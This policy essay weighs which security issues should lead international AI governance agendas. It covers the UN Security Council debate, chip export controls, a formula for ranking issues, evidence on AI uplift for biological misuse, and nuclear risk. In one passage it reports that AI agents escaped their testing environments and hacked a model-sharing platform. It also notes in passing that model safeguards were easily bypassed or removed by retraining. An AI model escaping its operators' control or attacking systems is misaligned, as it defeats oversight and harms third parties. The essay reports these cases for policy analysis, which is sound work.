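# Which Security Issues Should Lead International AI Governance Agendas

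## The question, the competing issues and the tests for ranking them

International AI governance is the effort by governments, and by the bodies they create, to manage artificial intelligence across borders through rules, warnings and mutual help. It needs an agenda because ministers have little time and negotiators can rarely settle everything at once. The lead issue is the one an agenda puts first, and governments disagree about what it should be.

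They did so in public at the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. France held the Council's presidency that month and called ministers together for a briefing on frontier AI, the most advanced models available at a given time. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control. France said it raised the subject there because AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

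Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, answered that Washington "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control" over superintelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI in general. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* reports that the president had urged the General Assembly to adopt the term the day before because he thought "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, attacked "certain major Powers" for trying to keep their technological edge "through monopoly", according to the news agency dpa-AFX, and said that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

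To some extent, Kratsios and Fu were addressing different questions. Kratsios spoke about who may write the rules and Fu about who gets the technology, though neither denied that the technology can do damage. Kratsios listed American work on testing new models and coordinating repairs to software vulnerabilities. Fu wanted emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Their governments reached a narrow deal on AI incidents that same week, which the Center on International Cooperation counts among the week's main developments.

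Much of the dispute is about hardware. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models, and specialised chips supply most of it. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, and each later use takes more. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining tenth or so, according to UN scientific panel figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). A country without the compute to train a frontier model can still use an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model responds) anyone can download and run. Open-weight models therefore give poorer countries a way to use the technology, but they also make dangerous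 uses harder to restrict, because no government can recall the copies once a developer has published the parameters.

### The candidates

The dispute over chip access has the clearest winners and losers. The United States uses export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips from China. These rules require a government licence before goods, software or know-how can go to certain countries or users. China objects to the controls, and the United States refuses to negotiate over them.

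China and many developing countries would rather the agenda start with every country's right to develop AI and with capacity-building, which means helping countries gain the computing power, skills and institutions to build, use and govern it. Interest in domestic capacity extends well beyond these countries. President Macron of France told the UN General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and language models, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States offers instead what Kratsios calls real AI sovereignty. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) explains this as owning and using the best available technology, with American components on offer, rather than aiming for full self-sufficiency.

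Biological misuse means using AI to make or spread a pathogen or toxin when doing so without AI would have been harder or impossible. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the Council for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He offered it as an example of a narrow agreement that all countries could support, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

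Nuclear risk covers two worries. The first is the use of AI in nuclear command and control, the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack and order or prevent the use of nuclear weapons. *AI innovation must serve humanity, not undermine it, cautions UN* (SACPA, 2025) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council in September 2025 that nuclear decisions must always remain with humans. The second worry is that AI could help a new state or group build a nuclear weapon.

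The last candidate combines cyberattack and loss of control. Loss of control means an AI system acting outside the limits its operators set, in ways they cannot promptly stop. The two are grouped because they occurred together in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

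Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Council that concentration of power was one of three major threats. It is hard to treat as a separate candidate because the arguments over chips and over the right to develop AI are largely about it.

### The forums

Where talks take place partly determines which issues come first. Talks between Washington and Beijing can move quickly on one or two points, but other states have no say in choosing them. The UN Security Council has 15 members and a mandate limited to peace and security. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, seats all 193 UN member states. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* lists the Dialogue's subjects, which range from safe development to capacity gaps in poorer countries and the social and economic effects of AI.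 Tanner and colleagues note that in consultations before the meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

International groups choose their members, and this largely determines the subjects they take up. The G7 brings together rich democracies. Pax Silica, an American-led group, works on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths and had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Twenty-nine countries have signed the agreement for China's rival project, a World AI Cooperation Organization with a planned seat in Shanghai. The AI summits move from country to country, and each host sets the theme. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi, Kratsios (2026) credited Vice President Vance with trying to shift the focus of the previous year's Paris summit from safety to opportunity.

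A government that refuses to discuss an issue in one forum may still discuss it in another. The Trump administration opposes working with international bodies on any framework for AI, yet it talks with allies about joint responses to certain national security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). Russia's deputy envoy told the Council that states should decide on controls at the national level and that dialogue should be intergovernmental, Shang and Tan (2026) reported in Chinese for Xinhua in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. The American objection to UN rules has also persisted. Kratsios had used the same words, "totally rejects", at the Council a year earlier, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Any estimate of the odds of a universal agreement on AI has to start from that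 objection.

### Three meanings of "lead"

An issue can lead an agenda in three senses. Negotiators may take it up first. They may give it their senior people and political capital because it matters most. Or they may be unwilling or unable to settle the other issues until they have settled it.

In Cold War arms control, the issue settled first was not always the most important. By July 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had bargained for six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but could not agree on the number and conduct of inspections on Soviet soil. They turned to a limited ban that needed no inspectors, because each side could easily tell if the other resumed testing in the atmosphere. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts that Kennedy, and probably Khrushchev, saw the limited ban as better than nothing but less valuable than a full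 one. Verification, by contrast, was a condition for an agreement on missile numbers. Moscow would not admit American inspectors, so that agreement had to wait until reconnaissance satellites could count the missiles.

Some disputes over which issue should come first disappear once the parties say which meaning of "first" they intend. At the Security Council, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for rapid systems to report and classify AI incidents, and Amodei asked for the ban on AI-made biological weapons. Suppose one delegation makes Altman's item its lead issue and another chooses Amodei's. The first may mean only that an incident channel, an agreed line by which one government alerts another to a serious AI event, could be running within months. The second may mean that an engineered epidemic would kill more people than anything else on the list. These positions are compatible,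 so the delegations can put the channel on the programme of the first meeting and give the biological talks the larger team and the longer schedule.

Other disputes remain even when governments understand what "first" means. One government might refuse to sign anything else unless chip controls are loosened, while another refuses to discuss chip controls. The government demanding looser controls is using what diplomats call issue linkage, which means making agreement on one issue depend on agreement on another. It chose that condition and can drop it. Technical conditions are harder to change. Nobody can enforce a ceiling on compute without some way to find and count the chips, whatever anyone decides about linkage.

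### Five tests and a formula

To say that an issue is first in importance one needs some measure of importance. Five questions do most of the work.

1. How large is the harm? This covers both how bad the event would be and how likely it is over some fixed period. Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", in the words that The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes. Trump had dismissed such warnings the day before. They disagree on this test, and no amount of procedure will reconcile them.
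2. How much does AI add? Epidemics and nuclear war were dangers long before language models. What counts is uplift: how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the other tools they already have, together with any harm that AI systems do unprompted.
3. How much of that could an agreement remove, beyond what states would do alone? Kratsios's speech implies that the answer is very little, because each country can legislate for itself. Bengio told the same meeting that the threat is one "that none can contain alone", which implies the opposite.
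4. Do rivals share the interest? An agreement that costs one side what it gives the other has poor prospects, however large the harm.
5. Can anyone check compliance? Verification is the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Without it, each has to take the others' word.

A simple product puts the answers together:

V = H × r × a × c

H is the expected harm that AI will add over a fixed period if states reach no agreement, measured in deaths, money or any other unit, provided it is the same for every issue. It combines the first two tests and already includes the probability of the event. The removable share, r, is the fraction of H that the agreement would prevent if every party kept it, beyond what national measures would prevent anyway. The probability that the states whose participation matters reach the agreement within the period is a, and the probability that they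 then comply is c. V is the expected harm averted by attempting an agreement.

Two invented issues show how this works. The first has a harm of 100 units, of which an agreement could remove half, with a 10% chance of agreement and a 40% chance of compliance, which gives 100 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2. The second has a harm of 10 units, of which an agreement could remove 60%, with a 70% chance of agreement and an 80% chance of compliance, which gives 10 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 3.36. The second issue ranks higher even though its harm is a tenth as large. But if the chance of agreement on the first issue were 17% instead of 10%, the two would be about level, and few people can estimate the chance of a treaty precisely enough to tell 10% from 17%.

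That fragility is the formula's most obvious weakness. All four inputs are guesses, and their errors multiply. If each input is twice its true value, V is sixteen times too high. A ranking is trustworthy only if it holds when the inputs change by large amounts.

The inputs also depend on one another. States that see no way of checking a deal tend not to bargain over it seriously, so a low c lowers a. A stricter text raises r but lowers a, which is the tradeoff Kennedy and Khrushchev faced in choosing between a full nuclear test ban and a partial one. Scores therefore make sense only for particular agreements, not for whole issues such as "biological misuse" or "chips".

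The product also ignores links between issues. If settling one issue makes agreement on a second more likely, the first issue's score should include an extra term, equal to the rise in the second issue's a multiplied by the second issue's H, r and c. An incident channel with a small V of its own might therefore belong on the agenda if it gave two governments practice at believing each other. A high a does not necessarily justify first place either. An organiser controls only the extra chance of agreement that first place brings, and some agreements would be reached just as soon from the bottom of the list.

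V measures harm averted, but not fairness or what each signatory gives up. A treaty that froze the present distribution of compute, three-quarters of which is in one country, might therefore score very well. Unfairness affects V only when the states that resent the terms are strong enough to block them, which lowers a. Fu's complaint about a rich countries' game concerns this kind of unfairness, and a delegation that finds it persuasive will have to weigh it separately.

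### Shared fears and opposed interests

The fourth and fifth tests rest on an older body of theory about when rival states cooperate. In the preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1980) recalls a former British defence minister who was writing about disarmament and told him how much the book had helped his thinking. The idea that had helped was the book's basic one, that a single conflict can involve both shared and opposing interests. The minister had known that rivals can have interests in common, but he had supposed that those interests could be separated from the conflict.

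Stein (1982), in *Coordination and Collaboration*, sorts such mixed situations by what prevents a good outcome. In a dilemma of common aversions, all sides want to avoid the same result but disagree about how. For example, two airlines both want to avoid a collision, but each prefers the traffic rule that suits its own routes. Once they have a rule, breaking it endangers whoever breaks it. Stein calls such an arrangement self-enforcing in the strict sense that defecting immediately and directly harms the defector, without anyone having to retaliate.

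A dilemma of common interests is harder to resolve. Its standard model is the prisoners' dilemma. Suppose that two states can each restrain a weapons programme or race ahead. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by holding back. Agreements here need monitoring and some means of securing compliance, because each state always has an incentive to cheat.

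Pure opposition, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, falls outside both dilemmas and leaves the two sides nothing to agree on. Stein grants that some pairs of states may be purely opposed on some matters, but points out that in a world of more than two states, not every pair can be.

Fearon thinks it is a mistake to ask which of Stein's dilemmas an issue belongs to, because almost every attempt at cooperation, he argues, involves a bargaining problem followed by an enforcement problem. In the bargaining problem, several possible deals would all beat no deal, but the parties rank them differently. The enforcement problem resembles the prisoners' dilemma. The longer the parties expect an agreement to last, the better the threat of future retaliation deters cheating, but the more each party gains by holding out for good terms before signing. In June 1955 the US secretary of state,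 John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that Washington should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. He knew the arms race was costly but preferred to wait. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States leads in AI "by a lot" and that whoever wins the technology wins. If he believes this, he has much the same reason to wait.

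Fearon also explains when concern about relative gains, the worry that a rival will gain more from a deal, can block an agreement that would benefit both sides. This can happen only if the states cannot commit not to use their gains as leverage later and cannot divide those gains in a way that preserves the current balance of power. Tit-for-tat then fails because the weaker party has lost the means to retaliate by the time it wants to.

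Chip access between the United States and China looks most like this. Chips keep computing for years after delivery, so if that computing adds to Chinese power, a later American embargo may come too late. How much power chips confer is an empirical question, and if it is less than Washington assumes, the dispute moves back towards ordinary bargaining. The dispute over a claimed right to develop AI is already mostly bargaining. Giving a poor country training and public-sector tools takes little from anyone else, and the difficulty is agreeing who pays and whose technology is used. Where the right means a right to advanced chips, it conflicts with American export controls.

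On each of the remaining issues, governments share some interests but compete over others. No government wants a terrorist group to have a new pathogen. But a ban that also covers governments' own laboratories is a prisoners' dilemma, and governments have long feared that inspectors would spy. When an American negotiator assured Khrushchev that inspections would not be used for spying, he replied, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Nuclear powers all have reason to fear a launch that a machine sets off by mistake, and most would like to keep more states from building a bomb. But each may be tempted to use software to speed up its own warning systems, and a rival cannot easily see whether it has.

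Whether states share an interest in preventing cyberattacks depends on the attacker. States hack one another deliberately and will not readily stop, but an AI agent that escapes its operators' control serves no government's policy. Bengio was speaking of such dangers when he told the Council that it faced a threat "that none of its members would choose". Even then, a government whose own company caused the accident has a motive to keep quiet, so a channel for reporting incidents is less self-enforcing than an air traffic rule. A limit on how fast anyone builds more capable systems would create the most difficult kind of prisoners' dilemma, because it would offer the largest reward for cheating.

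## Biological misuse: what the evidence shows

The first argument for making biological misuse the lead issue is that a pathogen released in one city can reach every country, so a government cannot protect its people by regulating only the laboratories and AI companies on its own territory. All governments also want to keep pathogens away from terrorists. AI might give the most help to small groups and individuals, because most of them lack the expertise that state weapons programmes already have. The threat of retaliation may not deter these groups and individuals.

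Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who head rival companies, jointly called in June 2026 for laws to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, according to Semafor's *AI executives make rare collective warning on bioweapons threat*. They pointed out that AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on many technical questions. Few people doubt that an engineered epidemic could do enormous harm. The main dispute is about uplift, in particular whether a model that answers questions well can make a dangerous person more capable.

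### Where AI could help an attacker

An attacker has to know what to make and how (knowledge), obtain materials and equipment (acquisition), get the biology to work (laboratory work), make enough of the agent in a usable form (production) and spread it (release). Researchers have tested AI most heavily on knowledge, because it is easy to test with questions on a screen. At the acquisition stage, they have mainly studied whether AI-designed sequences can get past the checks that DNA companies run on orders. A few studies have had people do laboratory work. None of the human trials described below reached large-scale production or release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, concludes that AI does provide uplift, but mainly on digital tasks, and that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier.

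Help with knowledge can multiply a group's chance of carrying out a biological attack even when laboratory work is the bottleneck. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 20% chance of getting the knowledge right, a 5% chance of succeeding in the laboratory and a 10% chance of managing everything else. Its overall chance is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If AI raises the first figure to 80% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises fourfold to four in a thousand, which is still small because of the laboratory bottleneck.

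The bottleneck argument is stronger if the stages are linked, so that the people who gain the most knowledge from AI have almost no chance of succeeding in the lab. If a trained biologist already has a 90% chance of getting the knowledge right, AI can raise that chance by at most a ninth, to 100%, though it may help them in other ways. Chan and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report uplift separately for each kind of user and task. They suggest that lone attackers gain mainly information and troubleshooting, while organised groups can combine that information with skills and equipment they already have.

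### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps beginners in a physical laboratory. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked.

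Each participant worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type commonly used in gene therapy. Staff set the goals but gave no protocols, so participants had to find their own methods and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests, so those filters cannot explain the result.

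The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) did so. The difference is far from statistically significant.

Nine successes are too few to measure AI's effect with much precision. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group, at 7.8%. The team had planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. At the actual rates, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect if AI doubled the odds of success.

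Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 85%. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome.

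Based on the trial, an average gain above about 2.6 times looks unlikely for beginners using mid-2025 models on tasks like these. The trial does not prove that AI gives no help, nor does it establish the 1.4 figure as a real effect.

The AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked at a higher rate than the internet group. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded, about six days sooner than the internet group, where 55% did. But the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and beginners struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how a skilled person does the work. Four in ten members of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

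The trial left out buying supplies, setting up a laboratory and joining the steps into one project, so it cannot show whether a beginner could carry out an attack. Its results are also dated, because participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models can do.

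For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median respondent had expected 27% of the trial's AI group to finish. The virologists had expected 40%, the least accurate forecast of the three groups. The survey also asked for the probability that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After respondents saw the trial's results, the median answer fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat with newer models in which 25% of the AI group and only 5% of the internet group succeeded.

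Those answers allow a crude estimate of H, the expected harm that AI adds. Raising the annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7% adds 400 expected deaths a year if the typical outbreak kills 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it kills ten million. H therefore depends heavily on the size of the outbreak, which no uplift trial measures. A delegation that puts biology first because of H is relying mostly on its view of the worst outbreaks.

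### Tests on a screen

AI looks much more capable in tests that involve no hands-on work. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of difficult questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, against 22.1% for virologists working within their own specialities. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, that model was o3, and it did better than 94% of the experts.

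In 2024 the research institute RAND ran a red-team exercise, in which people play the attackers, and found no statistically significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams with AI and teams without it. Around the same time, OpenAI ran a test of GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain, which was also not significant. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so they are mainly of historical interest.

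Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The samples were small, with ten people from outside the sciences and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may partly explain why they did worse. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

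Zhang's participants used many of the same models as Hong's, so AI progress between the two studies is unlikely to explain why one found a fourfold gain and the other an uncertain 1.4-fold gain. The different kinds of work are a better explanation, although the participants and methods differed too. People in both studies also used AI imperfectly. In Zhang's study, models working alone often outscored the beginners who were using them, so practice or a better interface could raise uplift without better models.

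AI agents may narrow the gap between planning biological work on a computer and carrying it out in a laboratory. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in practical molecular biology, agents matched or exceeded experts. In the accompanying laboratory check, a model wrote instructions that a robot followed to assemble pieces of DNA correctly. Such a robot replaces some manual skill, but someone still has to own it and supply it with materials.

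Developers also run trials before releasing their models, and the results depend heavily on the baseline. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Some used Reflection's Beam and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. Reflection found no material uplift from Beam over Kimi K3. But a comparison with another recent model measures only what one more release adds. If every new model is slightly better than the last, each can pass such a test while the total help available keeps growing. The trial involved no laboratory work, which Reflection has begun to test separately for more capable models.

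### Models that design biology

Language models give advice in words, while biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences and generate new ones. In August 2026, scientists from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit in California, published in *Science* the first complete, working virus genomes designed by AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. Ozkan (2026) reported in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* that the team made nearly 300 of the designs and 16 produced functioning viruses. According to Watson's *KI-generierte Viren funktionieren im Labor*, the scientists had left viruses that infect people, animals or plants out of the training data.

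That precaution has limits. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which other researchers restored a modest part of the missing ability by training one of the models further. They also point out that a new sequence is not necessarily dangerous. To cause an epidemic, a pathogen needs several other properties at once. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory.

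Until recently, running these design tools required specialist skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can increasingly operate some of them unaided, which opens them to more people and lets experts test far more designs. A trial with beginners would miss the benefit to experts. The tools are also easy to get. Chan and colleagues report that one survey counted 1,107 of them in 76 countries, and that 61.5% of the advanced tools it classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

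### What the developers have decided

AI companies have had to choose safeguards before the evidence was conclusive. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in biological capability in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Under its rules, a High model could meaningfully help a beginner create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

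Zhang and colleagues recount that Anthropic had already placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, partly because the company's own trials had shown notable uplift. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches its CB-1 threshold, which concerns help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

A company may apply such a threshold because it cannot rule out the danger. A "High" rating is therefore compatible with Hong's result, which could not rule it out either. The thresholds show that developers take the risk seriously enough to accept costs and restrictions, but not how likely an attack is.

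### The sceptics and the replies

The most common objection concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily write down. A beginner can have perfect instructions and still kill the cells. Hong's trial partly supports this, since about 94% of all participants failed to finish the core tasks despite having a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks of paid time. Yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Chan and colleagues also cite a later analysis which argues that the barrier is overstated and that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. A beginner could still fail with accurate guidance, however, and nobody has published a large laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the dispute remains unresolved.

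James Lewis, an experienced American technology policy analyst, doubts that biological weapons would be used. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), he argues that they are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI does not change this. He counts only two uses, at a salad bar and in a subway car, which leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 and Japan's use of biological weapons in China during the Second World War. His claim that the weapons are easy to make is also hard to reconcile with the argument from tacit knowledge, so a sceptic has to choose between them.

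Still, Lewis has a point about intent. Few groups have tried biological weapons, and a weapon that may also kill its users is a poor choice for anyone who hopes to govern afterwards. That risk would not deter a group that wanted as many deaths as possible, but such groups are rare. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory. He already had the skills and the access, so a chatbot could have added little. Insiders like him are a reason to keep laboratory security on the agenda alongside AI.

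Developers benefit from describing their models as powerful and also from describing them as safe to sell, so it isn't clear which way their reports are biased. Outside studies are not fully independent of the industry either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund Hong's trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although the funders had no authority over the design. However, the trial was registered in advance and assessed blind, and its main result gave little support to the executives' warnings.

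Governments are often poorly placed to check what AI companies tell them about biological risk. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological*, which relays Washington Post reporting, says the White House had about 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of the Biden presidency. Under Trump, it has at times had nobody working solely on it. OpenAI has recently been briefing the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. A government that relies on a company's briefings to understand that company's product needs its own testers before it can negotiate seriously over test results.

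### What an agreement could contain

DNA synthesis screening is the most concrete option. Turning a digital design into a physical molecule requires making the DNA, which many laboratories order from commercial suppliers. The supplier screens an order by comparing the sequence with a database of dangerous ones and, ideally, checking who the customer is. Screening applies whether the design came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a privately funded group of former American policymakers, wants the United States to invest in screening that adapts to new designs and to work on it with other countries, according to Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*.

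Existing screening of DNA orders has gaps. Much of it checks for resemblance to known hazards, so it can miss a protein that AI has redesigned to keep its function with a different sequence. Researchers who found this weakness disclosed it responsibly, and updated software then caught many more of the redesigned sequences. Chan and colleagues add that suppliers' practices vary widely and that one supplier cannot see what a customer has ordered from another. Desktop machines that print DNA bypass suppliers, so the DNA they print is screened only if their makers build screening into them.

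An international agreement could help close these gaps. A customer turned away by suppliers in a strict country can try suppliers in a lax one, so each country's rule is more effective if other countries have it too. States could agree on a common definition of dangerous sequences, mandatory checks by suppliers and machine makers, and a way to spot suspicious orders spread across several companies. Rival governments may not want to show each other their lists of dangerous sequences or their scientists' orders. The SecureDNA system reduces this problem by comparing an order with a hazard database without revealing either. Screening would not stop someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or collecting one from nature.

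Shared model testing would address the doubts about company reports. Governments could agree on who takes part in a trial, what the baseline is and which stages it covers, so that results can be compared across countries. For design tools, they could build on an index by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, and RAND. *BioTIER* (2026) describes it as rating each tool by capability, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. Shared testing is difficult because dangerous test questions are themselves sensitive and companies will not hand their models to a rival state. Chan and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show that a particular private model got a stated score on a test without revealing the model. These proofs still require a lot of computation for large biological models, and a low score on one test cannot prove that a model lacks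 dangerous abilities.

Safeguards for open-weight models are weaker. Developers cannot monitor or filter requests to copies that people run themselves, and researchers have shown that further training can remove a model's built-in protections. Removing dangerous training data and making models harder to retrain both help somewhat, but researchers have partly defeated both methods. The key decision therefore comes before release, when states could ask developers to test a model after deliberate attempts to remove its safeguards and to withhold the weights if the results are bad. Open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, so tests of frontier models would give some warning of the risks to come. Agreement would be difficult because governments that want to build their own AI value open models highly.

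The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans the weapons themselves. It binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) notes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. Verification is hard because the same equipment serves peaceful and hostile purposes. Lewis recalls that negotiators once even considered restricting breweries. In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, with verification among its seven topics. Italy's ambassador Leonardo Bencini, who presided over the conference that created the group, said this had broken a 21-year deadlock.

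Progress has been slow. A session in February 2026 produced modest gains and a procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026). The August session also ended with only a procedural report, but by then 93.5% of the draft text was highlighted green, which marks agreed passages, or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The same source indicates that the verification passages only list what future discussions of verification might cover. Even full agreement on them would therefore leave the convention without inspectors.

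The United Nations' *Session Program* schedules the working group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, which leaves five working days for the remaining disputes. One dispute is over restrictions on transfers of biological technology, which bear on the convention's promise of peaceful use. Bencini was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Failure would leave little for the convention's 2027 review conference to build on, and some delegates have quietly begun to discuss using another forum. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has blamed the "international situation" for the biggest gap in the system, according to Asianet Newsable's *Biggest gap in bioweapons governance is 'international situation'*. DNA screening is more likely to succeed because the countries where the main suppliers operate could start without waiting for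 189 parties to agree.

The convention has been useful even without inspectors. CBW Events observes that biological weapons have not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators had feared, and it gives the convention a major part of the credit. A shared refusal to own such weapons can hold without inspections, at least among states that see little use for them. But it does not bind terrorist groups, so measures such as screening would have to deal with that danger.

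Trump proposed a different remedy in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would pioneer an AI system to verify the convention. According to Malone News' *The Invisible Inspectors*, a commentator's newsletter and a weak source, the State Department has since described possible uses at meetings in Geneva. The newsletter predicted that the plan would be a centrepiece of a review conference in 2026, but the next one is in 2027. CBW Events' account of the last day of the August session covers the draft topic by topic and does not mention an AI verification system.

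The idea has some merit, since software could search scientific papers, equipment purchases and DNA orders for unusual patterns. A government that found one would know where to look, but somebody would still have to visit the site, and the convention has no inspectors to send. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis cites the attack as an extreme example of how judgement from a distance can go wrong.

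## Nuclear weapons: AI in command systems and AI help for weapon builders

Measures against AI help for bomb-builders do almost nothing about AI in command systems, yet agendas often cover both in a single entry. The concern with builders is uplift, as with biological misuse. The danger in command systems comes from software that the nine nuclear-armed countries choose to install. A delegation that wants to put nuclear risk first therefore has to specify which of these two problems it means.

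### Help for weapon builders

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes a large industrial plant. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went to the plants that made the material, while about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

Design information was a smaller obstacle than fissile material long before language models existed. In the Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and judged the result credible. This suggests that a chatbot explaining the same public material does little to help a group without uranium build a bomb.

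An attacker with a small sample of a pathogen can grow more, which is impossible with uranium. Inspectors can also weigh uranium, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at civilian sites under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In that treaty, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology.

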